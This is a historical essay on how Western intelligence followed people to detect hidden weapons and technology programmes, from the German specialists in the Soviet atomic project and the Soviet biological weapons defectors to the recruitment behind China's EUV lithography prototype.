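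The papers and the river water corroborated what the British had inferred about a year earlier from the movements of physicists and the lack of industrial building. But Goudsmit wanted further investigation, and Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until Alsos had seized the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945. The Allies had the right answer by the end of 1943 but could confirm it only by invading Germany, and they had no such way to check the Soviet Union.

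### The specialists who went east

Once Alsos had established that Germany was not ahead, it concentrated on keeping German expertise from Stalin. American and British forces took scientists from their own zones and from areas they had agreed to hand over, and bombed the Auer company's uranium plant before Soviet troops could reach it. They missed some people, and Lowenhaupt, one of the American analysts who tracked them, describes that work in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*.

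In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal at Auer, had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. Four days after the bombing of Hiroshima, news came that the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz had flown to Moscow. Hertz had devised a way of separating isotopes by gaseous diffusion, in which lighter molecules pass through a porous barrier slightly faster. The physical chemist Adolf Thiessen was waiting in a Soviet camp with 18 co-workers. Manfred von Ardenne, Germany's foremost builder of cyclotrons, also went to the Soviet Union.

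The CIA later judged, in *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, that the Soviet Union had needed the German scientists because it had too few scientists and facilities of its own. Only some of the Germans had gone willingly.

The departures were hard to interpret at first, because the Soviet Union was recruiting hundreds of German and Austrian scientists and technicians for many different programmes. By the end of 1945 analysts could tell that well over a hundred were meant for atomic work, grouped around a few good scientists. Many of these scientists were famous enough for analysts to know their specialities, but analysts did not know what each group would work on or where.

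It took until the mid-1950s to complete the picture:

| Leader | Where Western analysts placed the group | What the group had worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Riehl | Elektrostal, near Moscow (1946–47) | Uranium metal, in production quantities |
| Hertz | Near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea (1946) | A variant of gaseous diffusion, not used in production |
| Von Ardenne | Near Sukhumi (1946) | Electromagnetic separation, not used in production |
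| Thiessen | Near Sukhumi (1946) | A nickel barrier for gaseous diffusion, in use after 1950 |
| Max Vollmer, physical chemist | Near Sukhumi (1946), later Moscow | Production of heavy water |
| Heinz Pose, reactor physicist | East of the Urals (1947, wrongly), then Obninsk, south-west of Moscow | A reactor design that failed |
| Hans Born, radiation biophysicist | Near Elektrostal (1947), then near Kyshtym in the Urals (1951) | Biological effects of radioactive substances |

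### Letters, timetables and an eclipse

Western services learned most of the locations by intercepting hundreds of letters the specialists wrote home. Lowenhaupt found this far more fruitful than trying to place agents in East German institutes. The letters normally gave a Moscow post office box as the return address, but one that Riehl wrote to his former secretary in October 1946 was postmarked Elektrostal.

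That winter Adolf Krebs, a German scientist, fled west. The Russians had flown him to Moscow without his consent to interview him for a job, which he turned down. He confirmed that Riehl was at Elektrostal and reported what several other groups were doing. He also repeated a rumor about where Pose's group might go, but it was wrong.

After Krebs and other interviewees defected, the Russians stopped telling East Germans anything about the specialists and strictly censored the specialists' mail. The censors removed scientific details but left in descriptions of the weather. In 1951 British analysts compared the weather that Born's colleagues described on particular days with Soviet weather charts. After about a dozen comparisons, only one hilly region still fitted, a stretch of the Urals around Sverdlovsk.

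A man named Rintelen had described his journey to join the group. He had stopped for a day in a city with an underground railway, which had to be Moscow. He reached a large town two days later, and the following evening took a five-hour train and then a two-hour bus. The analysts checked railway timetables, and the only journey that fitted ended near Kyshtym. The reactor that had made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb was in the same area.

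Analysts traced Pose's reactor specialists to Obninsk in much the same way, from letters that mentioned good swimming in a river, a market town half an hour away by bus and inconvenient trains back from Moscow. In August 1953 a military attaché took photographs from the railway that showed a tall stack of the kind a reactor usually needs, which gave physical support to the inference from the letters. In 1954 another letter-writer described a solar eclipse that covered 97 per cent of the sun. The US Naval Observatory's figures matched Sukhumi, which settled a doubt about whether specialists who used a Sukhumi postmark were really there.

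This was impressive detective work, but much of it came late. The British located Born's group two years after the first Soviet test. The method also depended on people writing to relatives abroad, so it worked for Germans but hardly at all for Soviet physicists.

### Soviet physicists

Soviet physicists had published little on atomic energy since the war began. American analysts had hoped to follow the programme through published papers, with help from secret sources, but Soviet security soon made this impossible. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out of the country (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

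Some published research was useful only with inside help. In 1947 and 1948 Dmitriy Petrov, a chemist in Moscow, published papers on "skeleton catalysts". They were available in the West, but nothing in them pointed to uranium. A defector who had worked for Petrov, nicknamed Gong, later described making porous metal membranes for gaseous diffusion by the same method as in the papers. The pores were also about the right size for separating uranium.

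The clearest evidence about the leading Soviet physicists came from a Moscow telephone book. A wartime newspaper clipping gave the address of Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences. CIA researchers rearranged the 1951 directory by street address and number, and found several hundred people listed under the laboratory's three telephones. Among them were Kurchatov, Flerov and Isaak Kikoin, who had recruited Hertz in 1945. The laboratory's entire senior staff had been in the directory, but finding them took a huge amount of clerical work, and by then the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

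### The estimate of July 1949

The American government was sure the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, expected one between 1950 and 1953. The CIA's July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the "most probable date".

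On 1 July 1949 the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, an interagency body that the CIA chaired, reached the same conclusion. It added that the date could not be before mid-1951 if the Soviet Union relied on a single method. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, notes that CIA analysts were still repeating the mid-1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, although the Soviet Union had tested its bomb on 29 August.

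An American weather aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September. When Congress questioned Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the head of the CIA, he called the estimate an error of "a few months". That was nearly accurate for the earliest date in the estimate, which was off by about ten months, but the probable date, which the committee's chairman read aloud, was off by almost four years.

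### Why knowing the people did not give the date

The analysts' earliest date for a Soviet test was too late because they misjudged when the first Soviet reactor started. In June 1947 they assumed that, at worst, the Soviet Union had just started a small experimental reactor and would then move as fast as the Americans, who had taken about 31 months from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test. That put the earliest Soviet test in January 1950. But the first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946, and 31 months from then is the end of July 1949, a month before the actual test.

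American experience offered a very good timetable for the earliest date the Soviet project could succeed, although Steury argues that it was not a valid guide. The analysts' mistake was to count from the wrong starting point, and none of the people they were following could have corrected this mistake. Kurchatov's team built the first reactor in Moscow, while the German reactor specialists under Pose were working elsewhere on a design that came to nothing.

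The probable date of 1953 rested on a different mistake. Analysts believed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium ore and that export controls were holding up its equipment. Following Riehl had given them good reason to doubt the ore shortage. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making large amounts of calcium metal. Auer had used calcium to make uranium, and the analysts already knew from letters that Riehl's team was still together, so they recognised the significance at once. Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, describes how they confirmed that the order was for 30 tons a month of calcium purer than any ordinary German industry needed, and that a shipment had gone to Elektrostal.

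That much calcium could have made up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the supposed ore reserves could sustain. Analysts trusted the ore figures, which came from pre-war geological surveys, and concluded that the project must be smaller than the calcium suggested. Lowenhaupt calls this hubris. Steury suggests that analysts from scientific backgrounds may have been unused to softer information from secret sources. Both explanations are plausible, and in neither case was the personnel evidence at fault, since it had led the analysts to the right factory.

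Other reports from insiders were harder to interpret. Krebs had described industrial-scale uranium production, which suggested rapid progress, but the 1948 estimate also cited information that slow progress had badly worried the top Soviet leadership in the summer of 1947. That information may well have been true, since Stalin could have been impatient with a project that was doing well. By that summer, his scientists had already had a working reactor for six months.

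The attention to heavy water was also misleading. In a cover note written for the State Department, R. Gordon Arneson welcomed the July 1949 estimate as the first based on reliable evidence rather than educated guesses. The evidence included definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. Arneson found "not even low grade rumors" of graphite pure enough for a reactor, although he did not dismiss the possibility. The first Soviet production reactor used graphite. Western services had known since 1947 that Vollmer's group and other German chemists were working on heavy water. Analysts who can see only some of a project's people tend to overrate what those people are doing, so this knowledge may have made the method look more central than it was.

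Houghton, in a doctoral dissertation on American atomic intelligence, judges that the effort against the Soviet Union failed completely in both collection and analysis. That seems too harsh on the collectors, who identified the recruiters, the German groups and a uranium plant within about two years. Lowenhaupt credits these early results with encouraging the US Air Force to watch for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected it. He was describing his own colleagues' work, and officials had other reasons to want a detection system, such as fear of an atomic Pearl Harbor. But if he is even partly right, evidence that the project existed helped the United States detect the Soviet bomb, even though it had misjudged the date.

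The fullest testimony came only in April 1955, when the atomic specialists returned to East Germany after a "cooling-off" period of about three years on harmless work. Hertz, von Ardenne and Pose ignored Western approaches, but many of their subordinates came over, and so did Riehl once he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize. Those who came over described the uranium processes in great detail and named the town of the enrichment plant, which former prisoners of war had known only as "Kefirstadt", after the local soft drink. Lowenhaupt thought analysts could not have understood later spy-plane photographs of Soviet uranium plants without their help.

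The Western interrogators found the Germans' mathematical theory of gaseous diffusion strangely easy to follow. Someone eventually looked up Klaus Fuchs's wartime papers on the subject and found the same symbols and formulae. The letters from Sukhumi had given no hint of Soviet espionage, which Burr estimates saved a year or two.

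## Have recruitment drives given covert programmes away?

Western intelligence services could track the German specialists after 1945 because the Soviet Union had taken well-known people in groups from a country the Allies occupied. Few states have recruited so conspicuously since. In the cases of Pakistan, Syria and Iran, someone noticed a specialist in a suspicious place, sometimes years late, but governments acted only when they had other evidence, such as purchases or photographs of a building.

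### Pakistan's expatriates

In January 1972 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader, decided to seek a nuclear bomb, and he needed specialists who were working abroad. Late that year two Pakistani theorists at the international physics centre in Trieste, Italy, went home to start a bomb design group. Outsiders would have had little reason to notice, since the centre exists to train physicists from poorer countries who then go home.

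The most important recruit, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, volunteered. He worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Bhutto and offered his help. The Pakistani programme was already more than two years old, but it had concentrated on plutonium, and Khan brought it centrifuge technology. Hindustan Times' *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* repeats the common version, in which Khan launched the programme by stealing blueprints from a Dutch laboratory.

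Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared an office with Khan, grew suspicious and told his managers. The Dutch security service also became interested in Khan, and in 1975 the company moved him away from centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan that December and stayed there. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, claimed in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could learn more by watching him.

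Pakistan's purchases caused it much more trouble than its recruitment did. In 1978 a British member of parliament asked about a sale of inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, and in April 1979 the United States cut off most aid. Canadian police found Khan's recruitment letters only in 1980, while investigating exports of electrical parts from Montreal. In them, Khan asked a Pakistani-born engineer in the city for help and told him about the project's progress, including the first successful enrichment in June 1978.

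Those letters would have been very valuable intelligence two years earlier. They also show that approaching expatriates is riskier than hiring at home, because the recruiter has to disclose something to a person who lives under another government and may refuse.

### A photograph from Syria

In April 2008 American intelligence officials released a photograph taken in Syria of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, standing beside a man they identified as Chon Chibu, a manager at the plant that made fuel for North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Chon had also appeared in a picture of the North Korean delegation to international nuclear talks.

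The photograph is the best-known personnel evidence in the case, but it did not expose the Syrian reactor. American officials said that nuclear contacts between North Korea and Syria had probably begun as early as 1997, and that senior people from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction started in 2001. Those visits suggested cooperation but did not reveal a site. In 2005 American analysts noticed a large, unexplained building in the eastern desert, but its outer walls hid its purpose. The decisive evidence was a set of photographs taken inside the building, which Israel obtained in 2007, reportedly from Othman's computer. They showed a reactor very like the one at Yongbyon.

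Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, more than seven months before the public saw Chon and Othman together. The United States had declined to attack. Its analysts had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium. Chon's presence could not show what the reactor was for, since a fuel engineer does the same job whether it is for electricity or bombs.

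His identity did help answer the narrower question of where Syria got the design. The photograph was useful corroboration because it tied a named North Korean specialist to the Syrian official responsible, and it did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the building.

### The explosives specialist in Iran

On 8 November 2011, the IAEA reported its concerns about possible military work in Iran (IAEA 2011). An annex described a system for setting off high explosive at many points almost simultaneously, which squeezes the core of an implosion bomb evenly from all sides. The agency had "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop the system and the high-speed instruments for measuring the experiments. According to a member state, he had spent much of his career on this technology in his own country's weapons programme.

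The IAEA had read the expert's publications and met him. It confirmed through three separate routes, including the expert himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. He was ostensibly there to help make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form when explosives detonate in a closed chamber. He had also lectured on the physics of explosions, according to Iran Times' *IAEA says Iran tinkers with bomb*. The IAEA's report did not name him, but The Washington Post identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian who had worked in a Soviet weapons institute.

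Albright, Brannan and colleagues (2011), in *Iran's Work and Foreign Assistance on a Multipoint Initiation System*, thought Danilenko might have been important to Iran's work on detonation. Porter (2011), in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, replied that he was one of the world's leading specialists in nanodiamonds and had worked on nothing else. His employment at a weapons institute is weak evidence against him, because large weapons laboratories employ people who never design a weapon. But his work on nanodiamonds does not rule out his having helped Iran's weapons work. Making diamonds with explosives requires understanding how detonation waves travel and how to measure them, and Iran could have used that knowledge for weapons without telling him.

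The dispute also covered a large steel chamber at Parchin, a military site, which the agency thought Iran had used for explosive tests. Robert Kelley, a former inspector, argued in Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) that weapons designers do such tests outdoors and don't need a container. His objection weakens the claim about the chamber more than the claim about the expert, whose presence in Iran nobody disputed.

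Danilenko had left Iran about nine years before the 2011 report, and the agency had first raised the possibility of foreign help only in 2008. Its evidence also went far beyond one man's travels, and included over a thousand pages of documents and information from more than ten member states. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on weapons-related work before the end of 2003, and that this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. It judged that the detonation technology was relevant to a bomb and to a small number of other uses, so even after interviewing the expert it could not completely exclude an innocent purpose.

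Iran also sought help more widely. Iran Times mentions earlier news stories about Iranian scientists who emailed many Russian nuclear scientists to invite them to lecture in Tehran. A lecture invitation is good cover for a first approach because universities send thousands of them and the guest need not know what the host wants.

Teaching can also happen in the experts' own country. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe how concern shifted from Russian scientists emigrating to foreigners training at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg, citing national security. This is a rare case of a government acting on a personnel signal. Acting was much easier here than against Syria or Pakistan, because Russia controlled the university and only had to cancel a course.

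### Would Russian scientists have gone?

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that thousands of underpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* explains that scientists could now travel where they liked, salaries had plummeted and research money had dried up. To gauge the danger, Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, asked 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists whether they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria and Iraq. About 20 per cent said they would.

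That would be about 120 of the people they asked. The question concerned working in a country, which could mean teaching chemistry in Tehran, so those who said yes were not necessarily potential Khans, which makes the share less alarming. Answering yes also committed them to nothing. To move, they would have needed an offer, permission to leave, and a willingness to uproot their families and perhaps face the Russian security service.

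Scientists' actual behaviour was less alarming. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to become traders and handymen. He could count only the sales that had come to light, so the true number may be higher. Even so, the gap between one in five and a handful is far too large for undetected sales to explain all of it.

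Suppose 10,000 scientists have relevant knowledge, 2,000 say they would consider such a job, and ten eventually take one. Even if all ten come from the willing group, 199 of every 200 people in that group do not leave, so an analyst who put all 2,000 on a watch list would spend nearly all the effort on people who would never take such a job. The ten might still do serious damage, as Danilenko's case suggests, so the low rate of departure is only partly reassuring.

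Scientists' stated willingness to do such work is more useful for comparing groups than for predicting what one person will do. Ball and Gerber found that scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it, and concluded that the assistance programmes were effective. Grants do not go to scientists at random, so some of the difference may reflect who applies and who wins. But a scientist with a salary and foreign colleagues plausibly has less reason to leave. The finding was more useful to governments for deciding how to spend money than for choosing whom to follow.

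### Post boxes, aliases and uniforms

Governments have long tried to hide the people they hire, and some of their methods created new traces. During the Second World War, all mail for residents of Los Alamos went to P.O. Box 1663 in Santa Fe, which hid the laboratory's location but gave hundreds of scientists from different universities the same address. Babies born at Los Alamos had the box number on their birth certificates. The most famous physicists travelled under other names, with Enrico Fermi as Henry Farmer and Niels Bohr as Nicholas Baker.

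According to a well-known anecdote, John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, noticed that many subscribers were changing their address to the same box in Santa Fe and guessed that something important was happening there. The story is plausible, since physicists read the magazine, but it appears to rest on Campbell's own later recollection, and he liked telling good stories.

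The authorities' involvement is better documented. In March 1944 Campbell published "Deadline", Cleve Cartmill's story about a uranium-235 bomb, and counter-intelligence agents came to ask where the details had come from. Campbell told them that the science came from research published before the war. His letters to Cartmill, in which he supplied the technical ideas, support him. Even if he did notice the changes of address, then, he already had a bomb in mind, as Flerov did. Someone without that idea would have learned from the same list only that many science fiction readers were moving to New Mexico.

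China hid its scientists for longer. Wang Ganchang, an experimental physicist, had led the group that discovered a new particle at Dubna, the international laboratory near Moscow. In 1961 he agreed to work on the Chinese bomb, took the name Wang Jing and disappeared from public life for about 17 years. The new name prevented anyone from tracing him through letters or travel papers, but it could not hide that a physicist known abroad had stopped publishing. His silence became much less remarkable from 1966, when the Cultural Revolution closed most Chinese scientific journals.

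India had to hide people for a much shorter time. In the weeks before its nuclear tests of May 1998, scientists travelled to the Pokhran desert in small groups, by roundabout routes and under false names. At the site they wore army uniform, because a group of civilians at an army test range would have looked suspicious. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who ran defence research, became Major General Prithviraj, and Rajagopala Chidambaram, the head of the atomic energy commission, became Major General Natraj.

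The CIA missed India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests, and its director, George Tenet, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why. Jeremiah reported that June that officials had assumed India's new government would behave as an American one would and avoid the consequences of a test. The governing party had promised nuclear weapons in its election manifesto. Jeremiah also criticised the shortage of human sources and of analysts assigned to satellite images. India had learned from 1995, when American diplomats showed Indian officials satellite pictures of test preparations to persuade them to stop. By 1998 Indian engineers were working at night and returning their equipment to the same places by morning.

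It is hard to tell how much the uniforms helped. They would have fooled a villager or an agent near the site, but Jeremiah's findings suggest that the CIA had few such sources. An analyst in Washington might have become suspicious if they had noticed that Kalam and Chidambaram were both away from their offices in early May. But two senior officials are often away at once, and an analyst who believed India would not test would have had no reason to check.

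### The chip machine in Shenzhen

False names have also appeared in a recent project that is industrial rather than military. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use very short-wavelength light to print the smallest circuits on computer chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never sold one to China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

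One veteran Chinese engineer from ASML was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his generous signing bonus. Inside, he recognised other former ASML colleagues, who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names. A second person independently confirmed the use of false identity cards. The sources said nobody outside was supposed to know what the recruits were building or even that they were there.

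The recruitment itself was much less secret. China began an aggressive drive for semiconductor experts abroad in 2019, and Reuters found signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) in government policy documents. Huawei's recruiters had been contacting two ASML employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. In March 2025 an optics institute in Changchun, which had helped with the prototype, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. The following month, Dutch intelligence warned that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies.

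Anyone could therefore see that China wanted people who understood these machines, but outsiders could not tell from this how far the work had got. The prototype already existed when Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a commercial machine, since ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype, made in 2001, to commercial chips.

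An analyst who had followed Lin Nan, the most visible recruit, would have been watching a different project from the closed one in Shenzhen. Lin, a former ASML specialist in light sources, returned to China in 2021 and runs a team at a Shanghai institute that filed eight patents in 18 months. Xataka's *No es trampa, es ingeniería* contrasts his published research with the Shenzhen project. His team fires a solid-state laser at solid tin, whereas ASML fires a carbon dioxide laser at moving droplets. CafeF's *Nghe tin Trung Quốc chế tạo nguyên mẫu máy EUV*, a Vietnamese account, treats the two as one project and says Lin worked under a false identity, which Reuters did not report. American analysts may have made a similar mistake about Soviet heavy water.

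Later reporting has mostly repeated the Reuters account without adding independent evidence. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, wondered in a podcast which former employees could be involved, and noted that service staff in China had not built the machines. Lin's career at least partly answers Wennink's question. However, Xataka says Lin worked on light sources for measurement at ASML, a narrower role than Reuters' "head of light source technology".

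In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised another possibility with ASML, that one of its own machines had reached China. Hindustan Times' *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned China may have top* reported that the company was left trying to prove this had not happened. ASML replied that it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had made, including 26 that were out of service, and nobody has published evidence against this. ASML cannot account for its former engineers in the same way. Reuters notes that European privacy law limits how far the company can track them, and that confidentiality agreements are difficult to enforce abroad.

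In July 2026 most of the outside experts in the Hindustan Times article on the dispute thought that the Chinese government's goal of working chips by 2028 was unrealistic and that a fully functional machine could be a decade away, though they conceded that China was moving faster than expected. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, announced its own light source. ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* puts its claimed output at just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need roughly 500. Experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, suggested that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and persuade the United States that its export controls are futile. Publicity is therefore no better a measure of progress than secrecy, since a government may have good reasons to publicise some projects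 even while it hides others.

The Shenzhen project was easier to detect than a secret weapons programme would be. China had announced its ambition to make its own advanced chips, and no treaty forbids it, so it could advertise for lithography researchers without admitting to anything. A state hiding a bomb programme would be unlikely to publish the salaries it offered. The purpose of the Shenzhen work was also never in doubt, whereas in Syria and Iran the purpose was the hardest thing to establish.

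Two features probably do apply to weapons programmes. First, China recruited mainly its own nationals and people of Chinese birth, including recent retirees, who have fewer ties to an employer that might notice a change. This fits Carrigan's finding that weapons programmes rely on their own citizens with foreign training. Second, the false names gave little protection against insiders, because engineers who had worked together in the Netherlands recognised each other at once. The secrecy failed when people who knew about the project talked to reporters. By then the government's effort was six years old and involved thousands of engineers, and the prototype had been running for months.

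## What have defectors revealed about hidden weapons programmes?

As with the Shenzhen prototype, much of what outsiders know about secret biological and nuclear weapons programmes came from a few insiders. The next section covers Iraq. In the other main cases, Western governments usually suspected a programme before anyone defected, and insiders supplied the detail that governments needed to confront a state or persuade doubters. Insiders were most reliable about work they had done themselves, and they usually came forward many years after the programme began.

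### Vladimir Pasechnik

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspections, because American and Soviet negotiators removed that part of the British draft. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

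In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis recalls that when he joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, its analysts were already convinced that there was a substantial secret programme. Many academics were sceptical, and the analysts had "quite a lot of the bones" but very little detail about weapons.

Vladimir Pasechnik supplied much of that detail. In 1989, while visiting France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates this to late October, while Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives March. Pasechnik directed a Leningrad institute that belonged to Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that the Soviet government presented as civilian biotechnology. He told Davis and other debriefers that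 Biopreparat was developing weapons across the country and that its scientists were trying to make antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria.

Few people in the network could have described its purpose with such authority. Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a long history of the programme with Raymond Zilinskas, explains its cover stories in slides from the University of Maryland (2013). Most staff were told that their institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. Others were told that the work was for defence against germ attacks. Only people with a special clearance officially knew it was for weapons, and at Vector, the virus centre in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 staff had that clearance. Many more must have guessed, and Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, thought only a child could have failed to understand.

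Although Pasechnik was an institute director, he knew little about decisions at the top. He said Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, had urged the leadership in 1970 or early 1971 to use genetic engineering for weapons. Pasechnik had not read Ovchinnikov's memorandum, and knew of it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. Zilinskas reports that former weapons scientists nearly all named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate. Their agreement makes Pasechnik's account more likely to be true, although some of them may have heard it from the same people.

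### The approach to Moscow

President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, at Malta about five weeks after the defection and did not mention biological weapons. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum about the programme. According to Leitenberg's slides, Zaikov wrote that by 1985 the Ministry of Defence had 12 "recipes" and the means to use them. Hoffman considers the memorandum very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world.

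Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept denying that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. On 1 August Shevardnadze told James Baker, the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior American and British officials pressed the Soviet leaders without success.

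Zaikov's memorandum is among the best evidence that Pasechnik told the truth, because Soviet officials wrote it for one another and had no reason to invent a crime. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, kept it with many related papers, which Western researchers obtained long after the Cold War. In 1990 the British and Americans had only Pasechnik's word against Gorbachev's. They kept Pasechnik secret, so outside specialists could not question him. His name first appeared in the British press in The Spectator (January 1993).

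The defection also warned the Soviet government, which an agent who stayed in the job would not have done. Hoffman describes how officials realised what Pasechnik could expose and began preparing for questions within weeks.

### The visits of January 1991

After long negotiations, Davis and a small British and American team spent two weeks at four Biopreparat sites: one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow, and Vector. The hosts had had months to clean up the sites, and they filled much of the visit with speeches.

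At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the team came to a six-sided steel chamber in a dark room. The hosts said the bulb had gone or the switch had broken. When a colleague passed Davis a torch, one of the Soviet staff seized his hand and held on for several minutes. The inside of the steel door was badly dented, which Davis took as a sign that explosives had gone off in the chamber to test how germs spread. The hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it did not fit.

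At Vector, the visitors saw chambers for testing aerosols, clouds of particles fine enough to breathe in. When they asked about smallpox, their hosts stopped the tour for about an hour to telephone their superiors.

The dents were independent evidence. But laboratories also use aerosol chambers to test masks and vaccines, and the Soviet hosts gave a defensive explanation whenever a civilian one failed. Davis had also spent months listening to Pasechnik and expected to find weapons work. The visits made it much more likely that such work existed, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, settled the question a year later, in early 1992, when he admitted to the programme and promised to end it.

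Further defections followed, and in September 1992 the United States and Britain got Russia to agree to visits to its military laboratories. Although Pasechnik's evidence had forced an admission, Russian negotiators obstructed the talks until they collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders and that nobody outside Russia knew when, or whether, the programme had ended.

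### Ken Alibek

Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director and a former head of one of its largest production plants, took its reply to the protest of May 1990 to the Foreign Ministry. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told him that "none of what is written here is true". Alibekov left for the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he claims to have given American officials their first comprehensive picture of the work. The claim is plausible because he held a more senior post than Pasechnik, although Pasechnik had described the network three years earlier.

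The Jamestown Foundation reported that in 1998 he said publicly that the programme had called for "hundreds of tons" of anthrax. Other evidence supports his account of Biopreparat's purpose and scale. Leitenberg found at least seven or eight reserve factories that together could have begun making thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. Hoffman reproduces a photograph taken inside one of them, the Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan, which was ready to make tons of anthrax.

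Specialists dispute Alibek's further claim that the Soviet Union had prepared to load germs onto intercontinental missiles aimed at the United States. Leitenberg gives several objections in his slides. Soviet engineers began work on a biological warhead for the SS-18 missile in the 1970s, earlier than Alibek said, but never finished it. The American intelligence community does not believe the weapon existed, and Alibek did not mention it in his official debriefings. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found evidence only of bomblets and of spray tanks for medium bombers, which could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska.

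Their conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is thin. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, notes that their history draws on interviews mostly with laboratory scientists and their managers, and that almost nothing is known about how the Soviet military planned to use its germs. He finds it hard to believe that such a huge programme produced only two weapons. Davis spoke of the missile warhead as a real achievement. Still, it is telling that Alibek did not make the claim in his debriefings, because a warhead aimed at American cities is the first thing American officials would have wanted to hear about.

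Other claims by Alibek are also less secure. He has argued that the Red Army used tularaemia, a bacterial disease, as a weapon at Stalingrad in 1942, eight years before he was born. Leitenberg calls the allegation spurious. Alibek also said that scientists had spliced genes from other viruses into smallpox. A project called Chimera did exist, but the examples Leitenberg gives are of vaccinia, the much milder relative of smallpox used in vaccines, with genes from Ebola and an equine virus. Leitenberg adds that none of the germs the Soviet Union stockpiled had been genetically engineered.

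Alibek is generally more reliable on matters his job covered. His agency, Biopreparat, developed and produced germs, while the Ministry of Defence decided how to deliver them and against whom. Zilinskas explains that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for such decisions and learned what they knew from military colleagues, sometimes socially. Leitenberg gave much the same advice in a talk, according to the historian Wellerstein's write-up, *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), which quotes him as saying, "Some of Alibek is right, some is not."

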